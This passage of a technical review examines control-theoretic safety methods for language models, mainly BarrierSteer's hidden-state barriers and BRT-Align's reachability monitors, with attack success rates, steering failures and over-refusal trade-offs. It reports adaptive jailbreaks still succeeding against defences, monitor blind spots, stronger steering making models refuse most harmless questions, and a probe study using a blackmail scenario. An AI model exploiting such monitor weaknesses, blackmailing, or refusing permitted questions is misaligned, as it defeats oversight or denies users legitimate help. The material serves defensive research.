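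On Ministral-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, SaP reduced the average attack success rate from 55.77% to 3.25%, with almost no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But Chen and colleagues found that under many attacks SaP could make Ministral's replies incoherent, and incoherent replies count as successful defences when the attack success rate is calculated. They also tried steering with ordinary neural classifiers, which were slightly more accurate than the polytope (92.9% against 90.8% on Ministral) but defended the models less well. A classifier learns from hidden states that occur naturally, while steering can produce states that never do, so good test accuracy doesn't show that a classifier will steer well.

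### How BarrierSteer learns its region

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace SaP's flat faces with curved ones and its search with a formula. They start with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of tests, and disguise them with nine attack methods. A language model then labels each reply as safe or unsafe, and every token in the reply gets the same label. This gives about 2.75 million labelled hidden states for each model, all from layer 20.

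Copying the labels means that the innocent opening words of a harmful reply, such as "Sure, here is", count as unsafe examples, so the classifier can learn which beginnings tend to lead to harm. It learns where the *unsteered* model was heading, whereas the safety value function for the car described what the best driver could still prevent. The copied labels are also noisy, since safe replies can start with the same words, and the millions of examples are far from independent because they come from 320 requests.

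The classifier consists of K separate networks b₁, …, b_K, four by default. Training minimises

L = Σ over safe h of Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(h)) + λ · Σ over unsafe h of max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε)

The first part of the loss penalises a safe state for every negative score. The second part penalises an unsafe state unless at least one score is −ε or lower. For example, if ε is 0.1 and two networks give an unsafe state scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.3. Training then pushes the 0.2 down towards −0.1 but does not push on the 0.7. The safe region is therefore the set of states that every network gives a non-negative score. Neither part of the loss depends on how hidden states change over time.

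### One correction, step by step

Dynamics come in when the model writes. Let hₜ be the newest token's hidden state at layer 20 and hₜ₋₁ the previous token's. BarrierSteer treats hₜ − hₜ₋₁ as a velocity, with one token as the unit of time. If every score at hₜ is zero or above, it changes nothing. Otherwise it solves a quadratic program, shown here for one barrier:

minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇b(hₜ) · u + α b(hₜ) ≥ 0

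and replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. This looks for the velocity closest to the model's own that satisfies the barrier condition.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and b(h) is the first. The previous state is (1, 0), the model's proposed new state is (−0.5, 1), and α is 0.01.

1. The proposed state has b = −0.5, so BarrierSteer intervenes.
2. The model's own velocity is (−0.5, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1.5, 1).
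3. The gradient of b is (1, 0), so the condition requires u₁ + 0.01 × (−0.5) ≥ 0, or u₁ ≥ 0.005.
4. The closest velocity that meets this is u = (0.005, 1).
5. The new state is (1, 0) + (0.005, 1) = (1.005, 1).

The second number, which is unrelated to safety in this example, does not change. LiSeCo's rule moves a state only as far as the boundary, so it would have stopped at (0, 1).

No solver is necessary for one barrier. The solution in closed form is

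new state = hₜ + λ ∇b(hₜ), where λ = max(0, −α b(hₜ) − ∇b(hₜ) · (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇b(hₜ)‖²

In the example, λ is 1.505. This λ is the length of the push and is unrelated to the λ in the loss. In the formula, the previous state affects only how far BarrierSteer pushes. The push is always in the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest at hₜ. When the boundary is flat, as it is here, the corrected token's score equals the previous token's score plus α times the size of the violation.

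This also explains why a larger α means stronger steering in BarrierSteer but weaker filtering in CBF-LLM. Inside a safe region, α limits how fast the score may fall, so a larger α allows a faster drop. BarrierSteer acts only on states outside the region, where α sets how fast the score must rise.

### Merging barriers, and Theorem 1

A formula also exists for two barriers, but not a simple one for many. Tran and colleagues therefore merge all of them into one:

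B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h)) )

B is smooth and never exceeds the lowest score, so all the barriers accept the state when B ≥ 0. A larger constant κ brings B closer to the lowest score. For scores of 0.2 and 0.5, B is about 0.195 when κ = 10 but about −0.35 when κ = 1, so B rejects a state that both barriers accept when κ = 1.

Theorem 1 states that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for B. The proof assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the finite difference between two tokens closely approximates how the hidden state moves. Under these assumptions, a state inside the merged region stays there, and for a state outside, each step multiplies the violation by at most e^−α. At α = 0.01, the violation shrinks by at least about 1% per token, so halving it could take about 69 tokens.

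The theorem's proof starts at hₜ and follows the velocity u, while the algorithm starts at hₜ₋₁. In the example, the proof's path leads from (−0.5, 1) to (−0.495, 2), which is still outside the region, and the algorithm does much better. But the algorithm can also do worse. If the previous state is (−2, 0) and the model proposes (−0.5, 1), the first number is already rising by 1.5, far more than the required 0.005, so BarrierSteer adds no correction and the violation stays at 0.5 instead of shrinking to 0.495.

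Tran and colleagues state that a hidden state may still lie outside the safe region after one correction, and that BarrierSteer provides no worst-case guarantee for text. A learned boundary cannot cover every possible text, and later layers can turn an accepted hidden state into a harmful sentence. An abstract of *BarrierSteer* on the ICLR website still contains the phrase "rigorous theoretical guarantees".

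### Results on four models

The main test used 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The static attacks used the same nine methods as in training to produce their prompts. The adaptive attack was not used in training and searched for prompts that work while the defence is running. SaP did much worse on Ministral in this test than in its own paper, which Tran and colleagues attribute to their stricter separation of training and test requests.

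| Model | Static attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

BarrierSteer almost eliminates the static attacks on all four models. The adaptive results matter more for security, because a real attacker will keep trying until something works. On Gemma, the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time, averaged over five runs with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. On Llama-2, a much simpler defence, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, did as well as BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack, reducing its success rate to 2%. But the reminder also made Llama-2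 refuse 68% of a set of harmless questions, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer and 42% with no defence.

The paper gives α = 0.01 for all the results in the table, but its list of runs shows that the Gemma, Ministral and Llama figures come from α = 0.1. Only the Qwen2 figures match the stated setting. At α = 0.01, static attacks on Ministral succeeded 8.57% of the time and adaptive attacks 61%. At this setting, the adaptive attack on Gemma succeeded 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

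Stronger steering has a price, which is easiest to see on Qwen2-1.5B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| α | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.9% | 62% | 28% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 57% | 28% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 25% | 29% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 13% | 60% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
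| 1 | 0.0% | 3% | 77% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At α = 1 the model is well protected, but it refuses three quarters of the harmless questions and loses a third of its MMLU score. On Ministral, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the average GSM8K score from 63% to 10% and raised refusals of harmless questions from 21% to 68%. An operator would have to find the right strength for each model, and a small mistake could make the model much less useful.

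Tran and colleagues write that BarrierSteer maintains performance on GSM8K, but Qwen2's score falls by almost half even at the weakest setting, and they do not explain the loss. The barrier may not be the cause, because SaP and two methods that steer in a fixed direction lost about as much on the same model, and the loss hardly changes between α = 0.001 and α = 0.1. The cause could be something all four methods share, such as the code that edits the hidden states.

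BarrierSteer is clearly faster than SaP. Its correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP's usual search. Generating one set of replies took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence, and merged them. The merged barriers reduced the share of harmful replies from Qwen2 from 22.77% to 0.86%, while a single barrier reduced it to 4.74% on average. They conclude that separately trained barriers can work together, which would let operators add a barrier for each new risk.

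The settings in this experiment make the result hard to interpret. With κ = 0.01 and 14 barriers, the formula puts B at least ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264 below the average of the 14 scores. Training does not push safe states to score above zero, so almost every state probably counts as far outside the merged region. The experiment also used α = 1, the strength that lowered Qwen2's MMLU score by a third in the other tests. Tran and colleagues report only the harmful replies for this experiment, not whether the model could still answer ordinary questions. On Gemma with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 shifts B by less than 1.4, yet the MMLU score fell from 71% to 44%. Some of the drop in harmful replies to 0.86% may therefore come from pushing the model so hard that it wrote little of use.

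### How much of this is control?

For the car, the dynamics connected braking now with the distance left later. BarrierSteer's dynamics are

dh/dt = u

In the general form dh/dt = f(h) + g(h)u, Tran and colleagues set f to zero and g to the identity, so the hidden state's rate of change is u, the controller's input. The equation therefore doesn't use the language model's own behaviour to predict the next hidden state. That behaviour enters only through the last observed step, which the quadratic program is set up to stay close to.

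With these dynamics, the controller can always satisfy the barrier condition by choosing a large enough u, except where the gradient of b is zero. Almost any smooth classifier is therefore a control barrier function, even if it classifies poorly. For a car, the condition rules out many functions because braking force is limited.

The structure of the language model makes the assumed dynamics even less realistic. A car that moves one metre starts its next second from the new position, but a corrected hidden state does not carry over to the next token in this way. When BarrierSteer changes a token's hidden state at layer 20, the change affects the layers above and the choice of the next word. The next token's state at layer 20 depends on keys and values that the layers below computed before the correction, so the correction can influence that state only by changing which word the model writes.

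Tran and colleagues reply that they use the equation only for a single step, as a first-order approximation near the current state. BarrierSteer then evaluates the barrier again at every token. This answers part of the objection, because the classifier always reads the real hidden state, so errors in the assumed dynamics do not build up from one token to the next. But checking the current state at every token doesn't predict whether later states will be unsafe, just as a collision detector could not warn the car at 35 metres.

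A language model can turn from compliance to refusal within a few words, so it has no equivalent of a car's stopping distance until the harmful information is on the page. This is probably the best reason to expect a local method to work. *RBCBF*, another barrier method, also lets the program go back and rewrite. It treats a violation at the end of a text as risk that has built up along the way, and uses this to choose where to intervene.

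Tran and colleagues also note that similar approximations have worked for diffusion models, as in SafeDiffuser. However, SafeDiffuser corrected the planned path, which was the model's output once finished. BarrierSteer corrects an intermediate vector, which the remaining layers process before the model chooses a token.

Ablations that replace one part of BarrierSteer at a time support some of its components. In the experiment with 14 barriers, 2.89% of replies were harmful with linear probes, compared with 0.86% with curved boundaries. Curved boundaries helped, but linear ones achieved about nine tenths of the reduction. Ablations on Gemma used the learned barrier only to decide when to intervene, then pushed in a fixed direction. Static attacks succeeded 18.17% of the time with one such method and 12.50% with another, compared with 0.00% for BarrierSteer, so a push that depends on the current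 state evidently works much better than a fixed one.

Neither comparison isolates the contribution of control theory, which only sets how far the closed-form update moves the hidden state. A direct test would keep the same networks and gradient but move each rejected state just across the boundary, ignoring the previous token. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the classifier and its gradient.

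Some researchers have kept the transformer's dynamics. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* uses a continuous-time model of a language model in which the tokens are the state. It proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that satisfies mild assumptions a control barrier function. The 2026 review *Deep learning from a control vantage point* describes the method as adding one token in front of every prompt, and says that a toxicity classifier then qualifies as a barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. This result is more substantial than assuming dh/dt = u, because the first token's effect has to pass through the model. But if almost every classifier qualifies, the proof cannot show that a particular one detects harm.

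*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) also keeps these dynamics and adds a stricter barrier meant to hold the system a fixed distance from the boundary. Across 150 simulated trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the boundary, although 1.3% of the undisturbed runs came closer than the intended distance. The test used a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, so it shows that keeping the dynamics is possible in a model too small to need a safety filter. BarrierSteer can run on models with billions of parameters because it leaves the dynamics out.

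### Classifiers without control theory

Tran and colleagues support their approach with work on Anthropic's Claude models, which shows that hidden-state classifiers are useful without any control theory. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on the hidden states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would refuse only 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

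The probe was nearly as robust as separate language models trained for the same task. It also made different mistakes, so combining the two worked better and used less compute. The researchers suggest using a probe as the first stage of a cascade, where it decides which exchanges need a check that takes more compute. This system doesn't change hidden states or need a model of the dynamics, and its developers can measure its errors directly on recorded conversations.

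These results support BarrierSteer's detection of unsafe hidden states but provide no evidence that its steering works. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer is not ready for production, having tested it only on open models with up to nine billion parameters.

SaP gives one reason to correct hidden states rather than reject requests. Chen and colleagues tried both with the same polytope. On Ministral, rejection reduced the MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5% because the polytope wrongly flagged many ordinary questions, while correction left the score at 63.3%. After a false alarm, rejection deprives the user of the whole answer, but correction may only change the wording slightly. This advantage is largest when the classifier is poor. If a probe raises a false alarm only once in a thousand exchanges, rejection rarely affects ordinary users, and the developer doesn't have to predict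 how an altered hidden state will affect the rest of the text.

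## What does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability add to monitoring generated text?

BarrierSteer checks at every token whether the current hidden state looks harmful. A safety value function would instead estimate how bad the worst future point will be, which a monitor needs to know to warn before harmful words appear. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) trained networks to estimate this value while a language model writes. They named their method BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube, and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first use of reachability analysis for language-model safety during generation.

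### The value of an unfinished reply

Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that the exact state of a language model is its key-value cache. They set the cache aside because it grows with every token, and use a single vector, z, which is the newest token's hidden state at layer 20. (They took the choice of layer from SaP, the method that encloses acceptable hidden states in a polytope.) The model always picks the likeliest next token, so nothing in its writing is random, and they write the dynamics as

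zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ + uₜ)

where u is a vector that a steering program may add. Without steering, u is zero.

The failure set is offensive text. An existing classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The margin function is

g(zₜ) = 0.5 − c(text up to token t)

The score ranges from +0.5 for text that is certainly inoffensive to −0.5 for text that is certainly offensive. Like the spill classifier for the Skittles bag, it doesn't measure distance from failure, so a polite opening can score close to +0.5 even if an insult follows three words later.

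The value of an unfinished reply is the lowest margin from the present token to the last one, T:

V(zₜ) = min over τ from t to T of g(z_τ)

The monitor flags a reply when V is zero or less. The program can then stop it, pass it to a person or try to steer it.

### Two ways to train the value

A small network has to estimate V from z alone. Karnik and Bansal trained it in two versions. The tube version, which they call RL-BRT-Align, uses the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, but without the maximum over actions:

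V(zₜ) = (1 − γ) g(zₜ) + γ min{ g(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁) }, with V(z_T) = g(z_T)

"RL" stands for reinforcement learning, although this version has no actions to choose and its equation only carries low margins backwards along recorded replies. The simpler final-label version, SAMPLE-BRT-Align, labels every token with the margin of the finished reply, g(z_T).

Suppose the margins of a four-token reply are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. Real text can follow this pattern if it quotes an insult and then condemns it.

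| Token | Margin | Tube value, γ = 1 | Tube value, γ = 0.99 | Final-label value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.189 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.195 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With no discount, the tube value at the first token is −0.2, so a perfectly trained tube monitor would flag the reply immediately, while a perfectly trained final-label monitor would never flag it because the finished reply counts as inoffensive.

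Karnik and Bansal used γ = 0.99, which limits how far ahead the tube version can see. If every margin before the failure is g and the failure's margin is −f, the value n tokens earlier is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ) g − 0.99ⁿ f

With g = 0.4 and f = 0.2, this turns positive when the failure is more than 40 tokens away. Even an insult scored with certainty (f = 0.5) after text scored as certainly harmless (g = 0.5) goes undetected when it is more than about 69 tokens away. This matters little for a monitor that warns only a few words ahead, but a monitor can't reliably judge the last paragraph of a long reply from its first token.

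The tube version also starts from the trained weights of the final-label version. Karnik and Bansal then gradually increase the weight of the recursion in the loss over ten epochs (passes through the training data). So any difference between the two versions reflects the extra training as well as the recursion.

### How well does it predict?

The experiments used five open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Llama2-7b, Ministral-8B, Falcon-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Karnik and Bansal collected each model's replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm with about 301,000 training prompts. They tested on 33,400 other BeaverTails prompts and on two datasets not used in training, RealToxicity (about 99,400 prompts) and UltraSafety (3,000 jailbreaking prompts). The two baselines were SaP and RE-Control, which estimates the expected reward from hidden states.

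The detection rates on Llama2-7b were:

| Monitor | Offensive replies judged correctly | Inoffensive replies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100.00% | 0.47% |
| RE-Control | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| BRT-Align, tube | 98.48% | 75.02% |
| BRT-Align, final label | 96.01% | 83.95% |

The baselines are easy to beat, since one flags almost everything and the other flags nothing. SaP did much better in its own paper, so its poor performance here may come from the settings. Karnik and Bansal reused SaP's default settings on new labels.

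BRT-Align is far better than either, but its flags are less reliable than the table suggests because offensive replies are uncommon. Llama2-7b gave an offensive reply to 14.09% of the BeaverTails test prompts. If the detection rates hold there, then in 10,000 replies the tube monitor would flag 1,388 of the 1,409 offensive ones and 2,146 of the 8,591 inoffensive ones, so only about 39% of its flags would be correct. For the final-label monitor, about 50% would be correct. On UltraSafety, where 4.05% of Llama2-7b's replies were offensive, about one in seven of the tube monitor's flags would be correct.

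Karnik and Bansal balanced the RealToxicity and UltraSafety tests so that half the replies were offensive. With that mixture, about 80% of the tube monitor's flags would be correct. A balanced test is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but an operator can't tell from it how many ordinary replies the monitor would interrupt. Stopping every flagged reply would cut off a quarter of Llama2-7b's harmless replies.

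Some of these false alarms may be correct under the tube's definition of failure. The test counts a reply as offensive only if the classifier rates the finished text as offensive, so the four-token reply above would count as a false alarm for the tube monitor even though it passed through the failure set as predicted. Karnik and Bansal attribute the tube version's greater caution to the minimum in its recursion, but they did not separately score whether a reply was offensive at any point.

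### The lead of seven to ten tokens

Karnik and Bansal report that the tube version detects offensive replies an average of 7 to 10 tokens in advance, or roughly half a sentence. In one of their examples, a footballer describes meeting a stranger, and the monitor flags the text before the stranger insults him.

Their table of detection times lists a different quantity, the position of the first flag in replies that turn out offensive. The tube version first flagged these replies between tokens 7 and 12 on average, depending on the model, and the final-label version between tokens 10 and 29. The largest gap was on gpt-oss-20b, where the tube version averaged 12.3 and the final-label version 28.9. The amount of warning also depends on where the insult appears. A flag at token 8 gives two tokens of warning if the insult comes at token 10, and ninety if it comes at token 98.

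A monitor can also flag earlier by flagging more replies. One that flagged every reply would always do so at the first token. On Llama2-7b, the tube version wrongly flagged 25% of inoffensive replies, compared with 16% for the final-label version. Testing whether the recursion itself gives earlier warnings would require setting both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and comparing how early they flag.

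The experiments also omit a simple baseline in which the operator withholds the reply until the model finishes it, then runs the RoBERTa classifier on the full text. This would score 100% in the test. The model always picks the most likely token, so the rest of the reply is already determined, and the classifier's label for the finished text is the correct answer by definition. BRT-Align's only advantages over this baseline are that it could save the time and computation of finishing the reply, or let the user read along while the model writes. Those advantages matter for a chatbot, but the methods should be compared on time and computing cost as well as accuracy.

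### Steering

The steering rule has two settings, a threshold α and a radius R:

uₜ = 0 if V(zₜ) > α, and otherwise the sampled ε with the highest V(zₜ + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ R

The program samples random vectors ε of length at most R, uses the value network to rate the state each would produce, and adds the vector that gives the best-rated state. This requires no gradients. The following table shows how many of the new replies the classifier rated as inoffensive, counting only prompts to which the unsteered model had given an offensive reply.

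| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final label | BRT-Align, tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The tube version rescued between 54% and 85% of the replies and beat both baselines, SaP and RE-Control, on every model. It was also faster, taking 0.8 seconds per reply on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 1.6 for SaP and 3.0 for RE-Control. On gpt-oss-20b, SaP was only about a tenth slower.

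The steered replies were less related to their prompts. Karnik and Bansal measure coherence as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of prompt and reply. On Qwen2-1.5B it was 0.466 with the tube version and 0.564 with SaP, and on Ministral it was 0.416 with the tube version and 0.550 with SaP. A small drop can be a good sign, because a decent reply to an offensive prompt should be less similar to it. But some of the printed examples are nonsense. Llama2-7b had continued one harmless opening with a question about sexual violence, and after steering it generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". In a better example, Qwen2-1.5B first generated practical advice for a patient who was thinking of self-harm, and after steering it generated a question about the patient's reasons.

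The effect is smaller over all prompts, since most replies were already inoffensive. In a single run, the tube version reduced the share of offensive replies from 8.0% to 3.2% on Qwen2-1.5B, from 9.9% to 4.1% on Llama2-7b, and from 1.9% to 1.7% on gpt-oss-20b.

These figures don't fit the claim that the filter leaves benign replies untouched. If steering fixed 85% of Qwen2-1.5B's offensive replies without making any others offensive, the offensive share should have fallen from 8.0% to about 1.2%, but it fell only to 3.2%. The 1.2% is a rough estimate because the two results come from different sets of runs and the exact figure depends on how the failures are spread over the three datasets. Still, steering probably made some previously inoffensive replies offensive.

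### Is it a backward reachable tube?

Karnik and Bansal define the tube in the usual way, as the states that lead to failure under every control u. They then compute V without any control, saying they want to evaluate how the model evolves by itself, and call the result an "intervention-free" tube.

In the car example, if the driver never brakes, a car heading for a wall at 20 m/s will hit it whether it starts 35, 50 or 500 metres away, so its value without control is negative at every distance. This value correctly predicts what will happen if nobody acts, but it doesn't distinguish a car that can no longer stop in time from one that can stop with room to spare.

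Similarly, a flag from BRT-Align means that the reply is likely to become offensive if the model is left alone. The paper's statement that a harmful completion is then "inevitable" is true only if nothing intervenes. In the paper's own results, steering rescued 85% of the replies, which would have been impossible if failure were unavoidable from the flagged states.

"Least restrictive" also means something different here. A least-restrictive filter for the car intervenes only when braking is about to become necessary. BRT-Align intervenes as soon as the forecast is bad, even if there would still be time to correct the reply later. With the threshold chosen for Qwen2-1.5B, α = 0.3, it also steered replies whose predicted worst moment had only a 20% probability of being offensive.

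Including the missing maximum over controls would probably not have made the monitor better. Since a language model can change course within a few words, the true tube would contain little beyond the failure set itself, and a filter built on it would not intervene until the last possible token. For text, a forecast of what the model will do without intervention is arguably more useful than the quantity used in control theory, but ordinary supervised learning can also produce such a forecast.

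The paper also describes V as an estimate of the worst-case evolution, but here the worst case is the lowest point along one predetermined path, whereas in the car's Isaacs equation it covered every disturbance within a bound. The analysis leaves out later user messages and the random choice of tokens, which most chatbots use. Even if the most likely continuation from a state is harmless, one reply in twenty from that state may still contain an insult.

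The equation zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) also leaves out the cache, which affects the next hidden state. An encoder may be unable to distinguish states that differ in true safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a paper on control systems with learned states, calls this variation in safety the *fiber defect*. It limits what any certificate on the learned state can guarantee about the real one. It can also go unnoticed, because a latent model may predict its own next state without error even when the encoder has discarded information that matters for safety. Karnik and Bansal did not measure how widely outcomes vary among replies with nearly the same layer-20 vector. Their only test of that layer used RE-Control, which detected offensive replies poorly from both layer 20 and the last layer, though slightly better from layer 20.

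### Values for unnatural states

The value network is trained on hidden states that occur when the model generates text without intervention, but steering uses it to rate states altered by adding a random vector. The training data contains no examples of what happens after such a change.

The changes can be very large because the rule picks the vector with the highest value without penalizing its length, although Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal.

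| Model | Longest natural vector at layer 20 | Radius R, tube version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80 | 100 |
| Llama2-7b | 3,024 | 120 |
| Ministral-8B | 218 | 80 |
| Falcon-7B | 117.5 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14,144 | 4,000 |

On Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, the added vector may be longer than any hidden state the model produces by itself. If the samples are spread evenly over the ball, nearly all of them are close to the maximum length. Qwen2-1.5B's hidden states have 1,536 dimensions, and in that many dimensions, half the volume of a ball of radius 100 is farther than 99.95 from the centre.

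Choosing the highest estimate makes the problem worse, because it favours states whose value the network overestimates. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, warn that optimising against an imperfect score can produce text that scores well without being any better. The snowstorm reply looks like an example.

Entesari and colleagues also show why a radius is a poor measure of how invasive a change is. Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the next token, and one that raises every token's score equally has none. For a small vector u added just before the model computes its scores, the change in the token probabilities is approximately

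½ · variance of the changes in score

where each token counts in proportion to its original probability. (The change is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) Their method subtracts a penalty of this kind from the reward. A similar penalty could make BRT-Align's steering minimal in a meaningful sense, although the formula would need extending to layer 20, where the remaining layers still process the altered vector.

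Another solution is to filter tokens instead of changing the hidden states, as CBF-LLM does. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value as the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the model continues to sample as usual. The filter removes every token after which this value would be below a threshold c, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The value network therefore rates only text that the model might have written itself.

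They also bound the false alarms, which BRT-Align does not do. Along replies that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, do not rise or fall on average. A non-negative quantity with this property seldom becomes much larger than its starting value. Averaged over prompts, it follows that the share of safe replies for which V ever falls below c is at most

c/(1 − c) × (share of unsafe replies)/(share of safe replies)

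For a model with 14.09% unsafe replies, the bound is 16.4% at c = 0.5 and 4.1% at c = 0.2. With the exact value, the bound holds for replies of any length, even though the monitor checks at every token. The argument fails for a learned value, so Einbinder and colleagues offer a second procedure that sets c using held-out safe replies. Their value depends only on how the reply ends, so it corresponds to the final-label version of BRT-Align rather than to the tube.

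### What does the recursion contribute?

The final-label version of BRT-Align is an ordinary classifier of hidden states, trained by giving every token the label of the finished reply, as BarrierSteer does. Comparing BRT-Align's final-label and reachability versions therefore shows what the part taken from reachability analysis adds. Karnik and Bansal helpfully report both versions throughout.

On Qwen2-1.5B the recursion adds nothing to the safety rate, 0.848 against 0.847. The tube version is ahead by about three percentage points on Llama2-7b and Ministral, but its standard deviations over five training runs are 6 and 17 points, respectively. Its six-point lead on gpt-oss-20b is somewhat more convincing, since both versions have standard deviations of about 4 points. The difference is large only on Falcon-7B, 0.540 against 0.286, where the final-label version does no better than SaP.

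One plausible reason is that the final-label version had few offensive examples to learn from, though each had a weight of 16. Fewer than 2% of Falcon-7B's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive at the end. Tube training also learns from replies that are offensive only in the middle.

But the two versions also used different settings. Karnik and Bansal chose α and R for each version by comparing the sum of safety rate, coherence and diversity across several values. On Falcon-7B, this search gave α = 0.1 for the tube version and α = 0 for the final-label version, so the tube version intervened more readily on the one model where it did much better. They also ran the search on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three datasets behind the reported averages.

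Across all prompts, the tube version loses most of its advantage. In the single run that Karnik and Bansal report, it left 3.0% of Falcon-7B's replies offensive, compared with 3.3% for the final-label version. The final-label version was slightly better on Llama2-7b and Ministral, and the two tied on gpt-oss-20b. The final-label version also had a higher average detection rate on Llama2-7b, 90% against 87%. The clearest effect of the recursion is to make the monitor act earlier and more cautiously, and a different threshold on the final-label version might achieve much the same.

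The experiments may understate the benefit of the recursion because they score only finished replies. In theory, the recursion does better on harm that occurs before the text ends, such as an insult that the user reads before the apology arrives. That is the right harm to measure for a chatbot that shows its words as it writes them, and a test that counted offensive passages anywhere in a reply could favour the tube version much more.

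### One classifier for everything

The same RoBERTa classifier labels the training data, provides the correct answers used to test the monitor, and measures the safety rate after steering. The baselines used it too, so they were not at a disadvantage. But the results show only that BRT-Align can change how this classifier labels a reply. Without human ratings or a second classifier, it is unclear whether people would find the steered replies less offensive, or even readable.

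Offensiveness is also a narrow kind of harm, since a recipe for poison can be harmful without containing a rude word. UltraSafety's prompts ask for harmful things, yet the classifier rated between 96% and 99.6% of the models' unsteered replies as safe. Three of the five models are base models not trained to refuse, so they are unlikely to have refused nearly all the requests. The classifier probably rated many harmful answers as safe because they were polite.

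Karnik and Bansal say their method would work with any classifier but needs richer notions of harm, including misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks. They also acknowledge the loss of coherence, especially on Ministral, and suggest control barrier functions or smoother filters as a remedy. They want broader datasets, user studies and tests against attackers who adapt to the defence before anyone uses the method in medicine, law or education. The survey by Nosrati and colleagues lists much the same needs for reachability-based steering.

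Later papers have mostly cited BRT-Align without testing it. Tran and colleagues group it with methods that use a learned score to search for better hidden states, whereas their own barriers act as constraints. They did not include it in BarrierSteer's comparisons. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object to its resource-intensive offline training and the extra computation it adds during text generation, and they also leave it out of their tests.

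A-LQR approximates each layer of the model by a linear function and calculates in advance how strongly to correct the hidden state as it passes through the layers. It doesn't forecast later tokens. On 1,000 prompts from the RealToxicity collection, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B. The models and the classifier differ from those in the BRT-Align experiments, so these figures don't show which method is better. They do suggest that a method can remove most toxic language without forecasting later tokens.

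Fomin, David and LeVi test forecasting more directly in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They asked whether signals inside a model identify a harmful text or action before the model produces it, or merely describe the prompt and the situation. They tried three kinds of signal on three model families, including one scenario in which the model could commit blackmail, and report three negative results. They did not test BRT-Align, but the same doubt applies to it. Under greedy decoding each prompt has only one reply, so a monitor that only recognises provocative prompts can appear to forecast offensive replies. Sampling many replies to the same prompt would separate the two explanations, because a monitor that forecasts the text should rate the replies that turn offensive lower than the ones that don't.

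## Can a barrier function keep a long conversation safe?

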